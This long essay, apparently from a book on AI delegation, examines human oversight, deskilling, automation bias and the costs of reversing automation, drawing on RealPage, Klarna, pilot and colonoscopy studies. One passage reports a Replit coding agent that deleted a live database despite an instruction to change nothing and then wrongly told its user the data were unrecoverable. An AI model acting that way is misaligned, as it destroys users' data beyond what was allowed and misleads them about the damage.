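Landlords in the United States have used pricing software with access to their rivals' private data, which the German stations' programs may not have had. RealPage, the country's largest supplier of rent-setting software, recommends a rent for each apartment. In August 2024 the Department of Justice and several states sued it for using competing landlords' confidential data, such as new leases and renewal offers, to make those recommendations. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham, according to WSOC-TV.

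Landlords always had the formal authority to reject a recommendation. But the complaint, printed in the Federal Register (2025), alleges that the software made recommendations easy to accept and slow to decline, and that RealPage pushed clients to turn on a setting that accepted them automatically. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this made recommendations harder to overrule. The software also favored higher rents, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), because it would not recommend rents below a floor derived from competitors' data but could recommend rents above the matching ceiling.

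RealPage settled with the department in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025), and a judge approved the settlement in May 2026. With narrow exceptions, RealPage may no longer use rival landlords' private data when it recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. RealPage may not hinder landlords from overriding a recommendation or reward them for accepting one, and each landlord must choose its own settings for automatic acceptance. The judgment lasts seven years, and an outside monitor checks compliance for at least the first three.

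These terms make it easier to overrule the software, but they don't require anyone to. A landlord with 10,000 apartments may still switch on automatic acceptance and never look at a rent. The limits on private data also would not have stopped the algorithms in the simulations from colluding, since they needed only each other's published prices. Such collusion is probably harder in a city with hundreds of landlords, because it weakened in the simulations as the number of firms grew from two to four.

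Renters also sued, and in October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The defendants deny wrongdoing. A suit by the District of Columbia continues, but a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. Greystar, one of the largest American landlords, paid several states $7 million and agreed not to use RealPage to set rents. It can comply by switching to another system, without putting people back in charge of rents.

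### Software that people no longer read

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output by the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer got accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company until April 2026. Output per developer took until the tenth month to double. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, the researchers estimated that AI itself raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level.

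The company's human reviewers could not keep up, because the number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only by half. The table converts the shares that He and colleagues report into counts, based on 100 changes before the order and about 310 by April 2026.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | about 146 |
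| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. By the end, AI wrote about 90% of changes and reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Reviewers who each handle twice as many changes have less time to read each one carefully, though an approval without comment can still follow a careful reading.

The company has seen no clear sign of harm so far. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. However, He and colleagues caution that these measures miss defects that surface late and code that becomes hard to maintain. They also regard the doubling as an upper bound, because the company paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects. In older code, the gain was small and not statistically significant.

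The pressure inside the company came from a target based on the number of changes accepted, regardless of how carefully anyone had read them. Other firms have gone further: Shopify now expects every employee to use AI effectively, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

Faster writing also increases the share of time saved by skipping review. Suppose a change takes 10 hours to write and 2 to review. Skipping the review cuts the total from 12 hours to 10, or by 17%. If AI reduces the writing to 1 hour, skipping the review cuts the total from 3 hours to 1, or by 67%. The review catches as many errors as before, but it now looks like the main obstacle to beating a rival.

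However, more code does not necessarily bring more finished products. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Some of the extra code may have gone into larger or better releases, which a count of releases would not show. But if testing and deciding what to build now limit firms' output, a firm that stops reading its code may gain less than its managers expect.

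### Delegation inside AI companies

The companies that build AI have the strongest reasons to delegate, since they get new models first and compete to build the next ones fastest. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. They said they used its Claude models in about 60% of their work, but most thought they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it. In January 2026, Anthropic said that AI wrote 70% to 90% of its code, and Boris Cherny, who leads its coding tool, said that AI had written all of his for two months.

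Both figures could be accurate, because an engineer may let AI write every line and still decide what to build and whether the result is good enough. Google made a similar distinction in early 2026, when it said that AI wrote about half of its code and that its engineers reviewed that code. The findings by He and colleagues are a reason to ask how closely engineers review it. None of these companies published the number of changes that no person had read, and all of them sell the tools they were describing.

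Research also involves deciding what to try next. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set a goal of having an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. An intern's supervisor still chooses the questions, but a fully automated researcher would choose at least some of them. If it worked on the next model, people would have to judge a system that its predecessor had partly designed.

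### How much authority agents have

Surveys of whether companies use AI agents provide little information about what the agents are allowed to do. In McKinsey's *The State of AI* (2025), 23% of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of agents in at least one part of the business, but no more than 10% reported this for any single function, such as marketing or customer service. The agents counted could be drafting letters or issuing refunds.

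In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic studied nearly a million actions by agents running on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, as sending an email to a customer would be. Claude made these estimates by reading each action, so they could be wrong where it couldn't see a safeguard. Among users of Anthropic's coding tool, new users let the agent work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from approving each step toward monitoring the agent and intervening when needed, which can be a sensible way to supervise a long task if they notice when to step in.

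In customer service, the clearest measured gains come from AI that advises human agents. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied about 5,000 support agents whose software suggested replies that they were free to ignore. With the software, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. A chatbot that answers customers directly saves more in wages, but the company using it pays for its mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

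The award was only about C$800, but the cost of errors can determine whether full automation saves money. If a human reply costs €3 and an automated one €0.30, automation saves €2.70 per reply. If each serious mistake costs the company €200, automation loses money when the chatbot makes more than one additional serious mistake per 74 replies compared with a person. If customers bear the cost of mistakes, the company has much less reason to care about the error rate.

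Employers often divide the work of hiring between people and AI. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs, mostly in the Philippines. Either a recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed each applicant, and human recruiters then made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers and were more likely to still be in the job after a month. The recruiters kept formal authority and apparently a good deal of real authority, since they judged applicants on fuller interviews. They would have less real authority if the software also rejected most applicants before anyone saw them. Plaintiffs suing Workday, a supplier of hiring software, for age discrimination allege something similar, and in May 2025 a federal judge let their case go ahead on behalf of a large group of applicants.

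The evidence is thinner for management. In a 2025 poll of 1,342 American managers by the careers site Resume Builder, 60% said they used AI in decisions about their staff, including raises and dismissals. About one in five of these managers said they often let it make the final decision. An online poll by a careers site may not represent managers in general, and a manager who asks a chatbot about a raise may already have decided.

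### Klarna's partial return

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a firm that changed its mind. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers' problems took under two minutes to resolve, down from 11. Klarna had already stopped most hiring, and its staff shrank from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to 3,400 two years later, largely because it did not replace people who left. Many of its customer service agents worked for outside contractors, so the staff figures don't show how many agents lost work.

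Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality". The company began recruiting people to answer customers from home on flexible hours, in a trial that started with two workers. He wanted customers to know they could always reach a person.

Klarna brought back the option of a human agent for customers who wanted one, but kept routine chats automated. News reports often described this as a reversal. By the third quarter of 2025, Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than when it was introduced, and had saved $60 million. Klarna could add people without taking the whole service back from the AI, so it never had to find out what replacing the work of 853 agents would cost.

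Competition pushed Klarna towards AI to cut costs, then part of the way back because it feared losing customers to firms with better service. The move back depended on customers noticing poor service, and they notice a bad chat much sooner than a change to the payment code that nobody has read.

### Whether firms must delegate or fail

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is an essay on how people could lose influence over society step by step. It argues that firms that keep strict human oversight will probably be at a significant disadvantage against firms that give AI more control. If so, strict oversight would be uncompetitive even if every manager valued it.

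Most firms have not yet faced such a disadvantage. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that about 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. A cautious firm that gave up all of that gain, and grew more slowly by the same amount, would fall behind by less than 0.5% a year. At that rate, delegating firms that began with a tenth of the market would need more than 400 years to win half of it.

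Mistakes can also remove the advantage of delegating. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, although its user had told it to change nothing. The agent then wrongly told the user that he couldn't restore the data. The user had given the agent permission to act, where a cautious firm would have allowed it only to propose changes.

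However, these figures mostly describe older systems and, as averages, don't show how much the top firms gained. In a trial by the research organisation METR in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI than without it. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many programmers did not want to do tasks without AI, which made the new results hard to interpret. Other studies found programmers 21% to 56% faster on isolated tasks, and He and colleagues think much of the disagreement may come from differences in how long the studies ran and where. Output doubled at the company they studied, and a software firm that forgoes a gain of that size would be at a greater disadvantage than one that forgoes 1.4%.

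The disadvantage also depends on what strict oversight involves. The company that He and colleagues studied could have required a person to read every change to payments or passwords and let AI review the rest, which would have taken a fraction of the work of reading all 310. A rival would gain little by dropping such a narrow check, unless human reviewers had become so much worse than AI reviewers that they only slowed the work down.

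Managers have to decide whether to delegate to AI before studies can compare how well careful and careless firms survive. Shopify and Coinbase pressed their staff to use AI in 2025, when controlled studies still disagreed about whether it made programmers faster. If enough managers expect to fail unless they delegate, they will delegate, and their rivals will see them do it.

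## How people lose the ability to take over

Organisations that delegate decisions to a machine usually keep someone on hand to take over if it fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why that person may be unable to do so. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, but her argument applies wherever people supervise a machine that does their old job.

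Designers automate the work they know how to specify, which is mostly routine, and leave operators the rest, which is mostly handling rare faults. Handling these faults takes more skill than routine running, but operators used to build that skill by running the plant every day. So when operators take over, something has already gone wrong, and they are out of practice for a harder task. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely step in.

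One thing operators lose is manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new target level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After a long time only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Worse, he can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own correction.

Even an operator whose skills are fully practiced needs to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time, and general training does little to help because it doesn't cover what the plant did in the last half hour.

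Newcomers may never learn the skill. The first people to supervise an automated plant had run it by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that automation was "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. This loss is easy to miss. If a bank has 40 officers who can judge a loan unaided, loses four a year and trains no new ones, it still has 20 after five years and may notice no difference, but after ten years it has none.

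Bainbridge also doubted that people could watch a machine well. Experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep looking for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if a company installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than the operator, checking its decisions as it makes them is, in her words, an "impossible task" for the operator. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but her ironies remained.

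### What pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, with and without various automatic aids. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, but only two said they ever practised with all the aids off. Even so, they had kept their manual flying skills fairly well. When they flew an airport arrival without the aids, they strayed from 10% of their assigned altitudes, compared with 2% on autopilot, and they almost never left their course.

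The 16 pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, which the flight computer normally does for them. Without it, only one completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to break off the landing, and three descended below the published minimum altitude.

The researchers then secretly switched off the warning system and made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot said that something was wrong, but five did not check it against the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 came close to a stall.

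Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost, or whether they had ever been good at diagnosing such faults. A 1971 experiment they cite supports the idea that pilots do lose skill. It retested trained pilots after four months without flying and found that their manual skills had held up but their memory for procedures had faded. Several accidents have led regulators to press airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, but practicing only steering would not maintain the skills that seem to fade fastest.

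Pilots whose minds wandered more often also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills only if they follow what the computer is doing. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that pilots make more mistakes while they are distracted, even if their skills are intact.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on their screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*) examined four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date. The study compared only examinations done without AI, before and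 after the software was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after.

The fall in adenoma detection is large enough to matter to patients, but the software may not have caused it. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine patients on their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors in a hurry would find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

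Detection with the software on was also low, at 25.3%. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of 28 trials found that AI raises detection by a fifth. An increase of that size would have raised the old rate of 28.4% to about 34%. The doctors may have become so dependent on the software that they did no better with it than they once had without it. Another possibility is that haste or a different mix of patients lowered detection both with and without the software. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not rule out this second explanation.

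*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often their examinations found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The rate for experienced doctors showed no clear change. It was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, it was about the same as before AI.

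Pedersen and colleagues suggest that detection may dip while doctors use AI on other patients and recover once they stop. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at a single centre, described in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, fits this poorly. Doctors there also worked both with and without AI, but their detection without it did not decline, and the better detectors improved. However, doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, and the team included developers of the software. The Norwegian study has gaps too, since it could not pick up a decline in spotting the smallest growths, and three of its seven less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last period. A temporary loss is therefore plausible, but present evidence does not show that it lasts.

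### Learning with AI, then working without it

Unlike the Polish study, experiments on learners can assign people to use AI at random. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, let some of them use an AI assistant, and then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used the assistant solved 57%, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, while those in the other group could get past the cutoff with the assistant's help. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a test before the assistant was available, the gap shrank, with AI users solving 71% and the others 77%.

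The session took about 15 minutes, and participants' pay did not depend on correct answers. Some may have tried less hard once the help was gone, so the experiment provides little evidence about lasting skill.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. The half who could use an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored about 4 points lower out of 27 on a quiz straight afterwards. The gap was widest on finding errors in code, the skill people need to review what an AI system has written. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own. In early trial runs, a quarter to a third of the people told not to use AI did so anyway, so working without it was evidently unwelcome.

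How people use the assistant may matter more than whether they have one. Four of Shen and Tamkin's programmers left all the coding to AI and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. This comparison is weak evidence by itself because the groups were small and the programmers chose how to work. But in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as people who never had AI.

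*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a supervised experiment with 211 people in which Contractor and Reyes found a benefit from using AI. Access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant for explanations, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it.

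Competition discourages people from stopping to understand the AI's work. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the four people who delegated to AI took 19.5 minutes on average, while the two others who stopped to understand the code took 24. A company that counts accepted changes, like the one He and colleagues studied, rewards the faster method. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, also found that people asked AI for help more often when asking cost them less. Their later skill was more closely associated with how much they still reasoned for themselves than with how often they asked.

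Few studies cover more than a week or so, but *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI-assisted practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had reached elite contests where AI is banned. AI may slow learning for people who let it replace practice, or people who were already improving slowly may have turned to AI for help.

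### Why reviewers accept wrong advice

A reviewer who has kept all her skills may still approve a machine's mistake. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence, including an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

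People can also be misled when AI fails to flag a problem. A study of ten British breast-screening readers included some cancers that AI failed to flag. The readers typically caught 71% of those cancers when working alone and 39% when working with AI.

Both experiments included far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient's health depended on the answers. Real error rates are lower, so a reviewer has fewer mistakes to miss but more reason to trust the next suggestion. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, doctors did about equally badly whether the same wrong advice seemed to come from AI or from a human expert, so the tendency to trust wrong advice is not specific to AI.

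Training does not reliably prevent people from being misled by errors in AI advice. In a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, some received advice from a language model with serious errors planted in three of six cases. They reasoned less accurately than the doctors who received the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

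People also fail to use good advice. In a trial of 50 doctors, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnoses, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. Adding a person to a good system can therefore make the result worse, though the trial did not establish why. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked the model poor questions.

### Forty-eight seconds a case

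Suppose a public agency's AI system decides 600 benefit claims a day, and one reviewer must approve every decision. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has 48 seconds per case. If a proper check takes six minutes, she can do only 80 a day. However conscientious she is, the other 520 decisions go out as the system made them, with only nominal oversight. Checking every claim properly would take eight reviewers.

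A more accurate system makes fewer mistakes, so she gets less practice at catching them. The table assumes that she looks at all 600 cases and that the mistakes are spread evenly over the day.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Errors a day | Time between errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 16 minutes |
| 2% | 12 | 40 minutes |
| 0.5% | 3 | 2 hours 40 minutes |

At a 2% error rate, the wait between errors is longer than Bainbridge's half-hour limit. Reading claims is more active than watching a dial, so the limit may not apply exactly. Still, at 0.5% the reviewer sees about 200 correct decisions for each wrong one, and she would be right 99.5% of the time if she approved everything.

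She could instead check 80 claims properly and ignore the rest. If she picks them at random and 2% of decisions are wrong, she will examine one or two of the day's 12 errors. She would catch more if the agency sent her the 80 most doubtful claims. But software would have to select them, and she would never see mistakes in the claims it didn't flag.

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict fully automated decisions. Others require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm, or that they play a meaningful part in the decision. Green argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also thought the policies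 could do harm, since human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look safe and shifts blame from the people who chose it to the staff who work with it.

Green wanted agencies to show that an algorithm suits the decision, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the algorithm's use. The benefits agency could test its reviewers by planting known errors among the 600 claims, as the bank could among its loans. But the agency might learn that it needs eight reviewers, which would remove much of the saving that made the system attractive, so competitive pressure gives it a reason not to run the test.

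More reviewers would not catch every kind of failure. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that doctors see these alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how well the program performs across a whole population. Someone has to collect and compare the results, which is a different job from approving cases.

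### When the loss is temporary or harmless

People who have mastered a skill usually relearn it faster than beginners learn it. The pilots in the simulator were rusty at steering but could still do it, and the Norwegian doctors did about as well after their period with AI as before. An organisation can count on such recovery only while it employs people who have already learned the work.

In some work, people do better with AI and show no sign of later harm. A Swedish trial assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI, so the higher detection rate did not hide a rise in missed cancers. Sánchez suggests AI helps here because it marks a spot that the radiologist can quickly inspect, whereas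 checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. That would also explain the disappointing GPT-4 trial, though nobody has tested the idea directly. The Swedish trial did not measure how well the radiologists would read scans if they had to work without AI again.

Other losses don't matter because nobody will need the skill. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) studied 55 students and found that 85% of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used it. But programmers can look a line up, which is partly why Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz. They also expect memory for the exact wording of commands to matter less as AI tools spread. Similarly, accountants gave up most hand calculation long ago, and they can easily replace a broken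 calculator.

Replacing a failed AI system with a better one still takes human skill in work such as lending or diagnosis. A bank, for example, can't judge whether a new lending system makes sound loans unless it has people who can tell a good borrower from a bad one without being told the answer.

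## Why switching back costs more than switching over

Lost skill is only one part of *k*, the cost of return. Suppose a bank that automated its lending eight years ago wants people to judge loans again. If it gets 10,000 applications a month and a proper decision takes half an hour, the bank needs about 33 officers who each spend 150 hours a month on files. It has to find and train them when few other banks employ any. It also needs new procedures, because its old manual describes forms and databases that no longer exist.

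The bank built its other systems around a machine's speed. Its website promises an answer within a minute, and the comparison sites that bring in most of its customers list only lenders that reply that fast. Even if the bank hired all 33 officers, it couldn't use them until it had changed the website and found another way to reach customers. Its contract with the model's supplier may have three years left. The bank knows which borrowers repaid, but for eight years nobody has written down why an application looked doubtful, so new officers have no past judgements to learn from. Staff and customers who like quick answers may also resist the change.

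If the bank only wanted to switch to another supplier's model, each of these costs would be lower, or at least different.

| Part of the cost | Taking lending back | Replacing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Hire and train 33 officers | Retrain the few people who work with the model |
| Procedures | Write and test rules for human decisions | Adjust instructions and checks |
| Linked systems | Rebuild those that expect an answer in seconds | Connect them to the new model |
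| Contracts | Pay off the supplier | Pay off the supplier and sign with another |
| Data | Build up a new record of human reasoning | Move the data, minus whatever the old supplier keeps |
| Resistance | Staff and customers who like quick answers | Staff who prefer the old model |

Switching over cost less partly because the bank still employed its officers when it brought in the model. It could introduce the model slowly and rely on the officers when something broke. The supplier also did much of the work because it wanted the sale. When the bank switches back, it no longer has the old process running alongside the new one, and few companies make money by helping a bank stop using their software.

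### Increasing returns and the QWERTY dispute

A choice can also become harder to reverse because other people have made it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur showed how a market can settle on one technology by chance. Suppose half of all banks prefer lending system A by a margin of 2, and the other half prefer B by the same margin. The banks choose one at a time, in random order. Each bank that adopts a system makes it worth 0.1 more to later banks, because more people know how to use it and more software works with it.

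At first every bank takes its favourite. But if one system happens to get more than 20 adopters ahead, its lead is worth more than 2, and even banks that would have preferred the other system choose the leader. After that the lead only grows. With these numbers, reaching that point takes about 440 adoptions on average, and nobody can predict which system will win.

The system that wins may be the worse one. If A is worth 10 to its first user and B only 4, but B improves three times as fast with use, B would overtake A once enough banks chose it. No bank chooses B, because the first to do so would get less value than it would from A.

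Human lending also has increasing returns, because each bank benefits when others employ loan officers. As fewer banks employ them, colleges close their lending courses and experienced officers become hard to hire. Each bank that automates therefore makes it a little more expensive for the rest to keep people in charge, and much more expensive for any bank that has automated to go back.

The keyboard is the usual example of such a trap. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) argued that the QWERTY layout, designed in the 1870s, won because of an early lead among typists. Offices bought the machines that trained typists knew, so more people learned to type on them. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, but hardly anyone switched to it. David cited US Navy experiments in which typists who did switch became so much faster that their retraining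 paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) disputed almost all of this in *The Fable of the Keys*. They found that the Navy's experiments were badly controlled and that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had probably been involved in them. In a 1956 government study, ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's keyboard as they had on QWERTY. With further practice, they improved more slowly than a group of QWERTY typists. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if a better technology is worth the cost of changing, somebody can profit by making the change. For example, an employer could have retrained its own typists and kept the extra output.

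They seem to be right about keyboards, and QWERTY is poor evidence that markets get stuck with bad technology. But their general argument is less reassuring about delegation. An employer who retrains typists pays the cost and gets the benefit, whereas a bank that takes lending decisions back from a model pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit may go to applicants the model would have wrongly refused. Where switching back is profitable only if all rivals do it together, as in the air defence game, no bank can profit by going first.

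Their argument is still a useful warning against calling every expensive exit a trap. If going back would cost a firm 200 and bring benefits worth 50, staying is sensible, even if the firm wishes it had never started.

### The gap between starting and stopping

In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, the economist Avinash Dixit (1989) worked out when a firm should enter or leave a market if both moves cost money. The same reasoning applies to delegation. For a firm with an annual cost of capital of 10%, a gain of €1 million every year is worth €10 million today, because €10 million invested at 10% would bring in €1 million a year. Suppose that delegation costs this firm €20 million to set up and €200 million to reverse.

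If delegation beats human decisions by a steady amount each year, the firm delegates when

yearly gain ÷ 0.10 > 20, or yearly gain > 2.

If delegation turns out worse than human decisions, the firm goes back when

yearly loss ÷ 0.10 > 200, or yearly loss > 20.

The firm keeps its current arrangement between a gain of 2 and a loss of 20. This is hysteresis, in which a choice persists after the conditions that justified it have gone.

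Suppose one of two identical firms delegates when the gain is 3 a year. The second is about to follow when customers begin to complain, and the gain turns into a loss of 10 a year. The second firm is right to keep its staff. The first is also right to keep using the machine, because switching back would cost 200 and end losses worth only 100. The 20 it already spent on adoption doesn't affect that decision.

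The gap shrinks if either switching cost falls. A firm that had kept its trained staff and could switch back at a cost of 30 would do so once losses passed 3 a year. The gap also shrinks for an organisation that cares more about the distant future. With a cost of capital of 5%, it would switch over for a gain of more than 1 a year and switch back once losses passed 10 a year.

The example so far assumes the firm knows what each year will bring. Dixit mainly studied firms that don't, and found that even modest uncertainty widens the gap a good deal. Suppose delegation loses the firm 25 this year, and its supplier has promised a better model. In a year the firm will know whether the new model has ended the losses for good or they will grow to 50 a year, and it considers these equally likely. The expected loss is still 25 a year, which is above 20, so by the simple calculation the firm should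 go back now, at a cost of 200.

Waiting is much cheaper. The firm loses 25 during the year and then has an even chance of paying the 200 anyway. Discounted by a year, the expected cost is (25 + 100) ÷ 1.1, or about 114. At these odds, switching back at once makes sense only if this year's loss is above 120.

Uncertainty should make firms slower to delegate as well. If delegation is equally likely to bring a gain of 8 a year or a loss of 2, the average gain is 3 a year, and delegating now is worth 30 − 20 = 10. A firm that waits a year, and delegates only if it learns that delegation brings a gain, can expect ½ × (80 − 20) ÷ 1.1, or about 27.

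But competitive pressure can outweigh this caution. If rivals would take customers worth 20 from the firm while it waits, waiting is worth only 7, and the firm delegates immediately. Firms seldom face similar pressure to switch back quickly, unless customers start leaving for competitors that kept people, as Klarna feared they would. Firms that fear losing customers to rivals may therefore delegate too early and return too late, even if every manager calculates correctly.

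Waiting is also less attractive when *k* is rising. In the example, switching back costs 200 this year and next. If it cost 60 this year, because the old staff had not yet found other jobs, and 200 next year, the firm should pay the 60 now rather than wait at an expected cost of 114. Few firms could make this comparison, since they would need to know what switching back would cost them in each year.

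### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Figures for the cost of giving up an AI system are scarce because few organisations try it and fewer publish what it cost them. The US Defense Department's removal of Claude in 2026 is unusually well documented. Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, was then the only AI model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Staff used it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and Palantir had built parts of its Maven targeting software around it.

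Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the company wanted to keep both out. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI could assemble legally purchased records into a picture of anybody's life, and that the law had not caught up with this. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but considered current AI too unreliable to run them.

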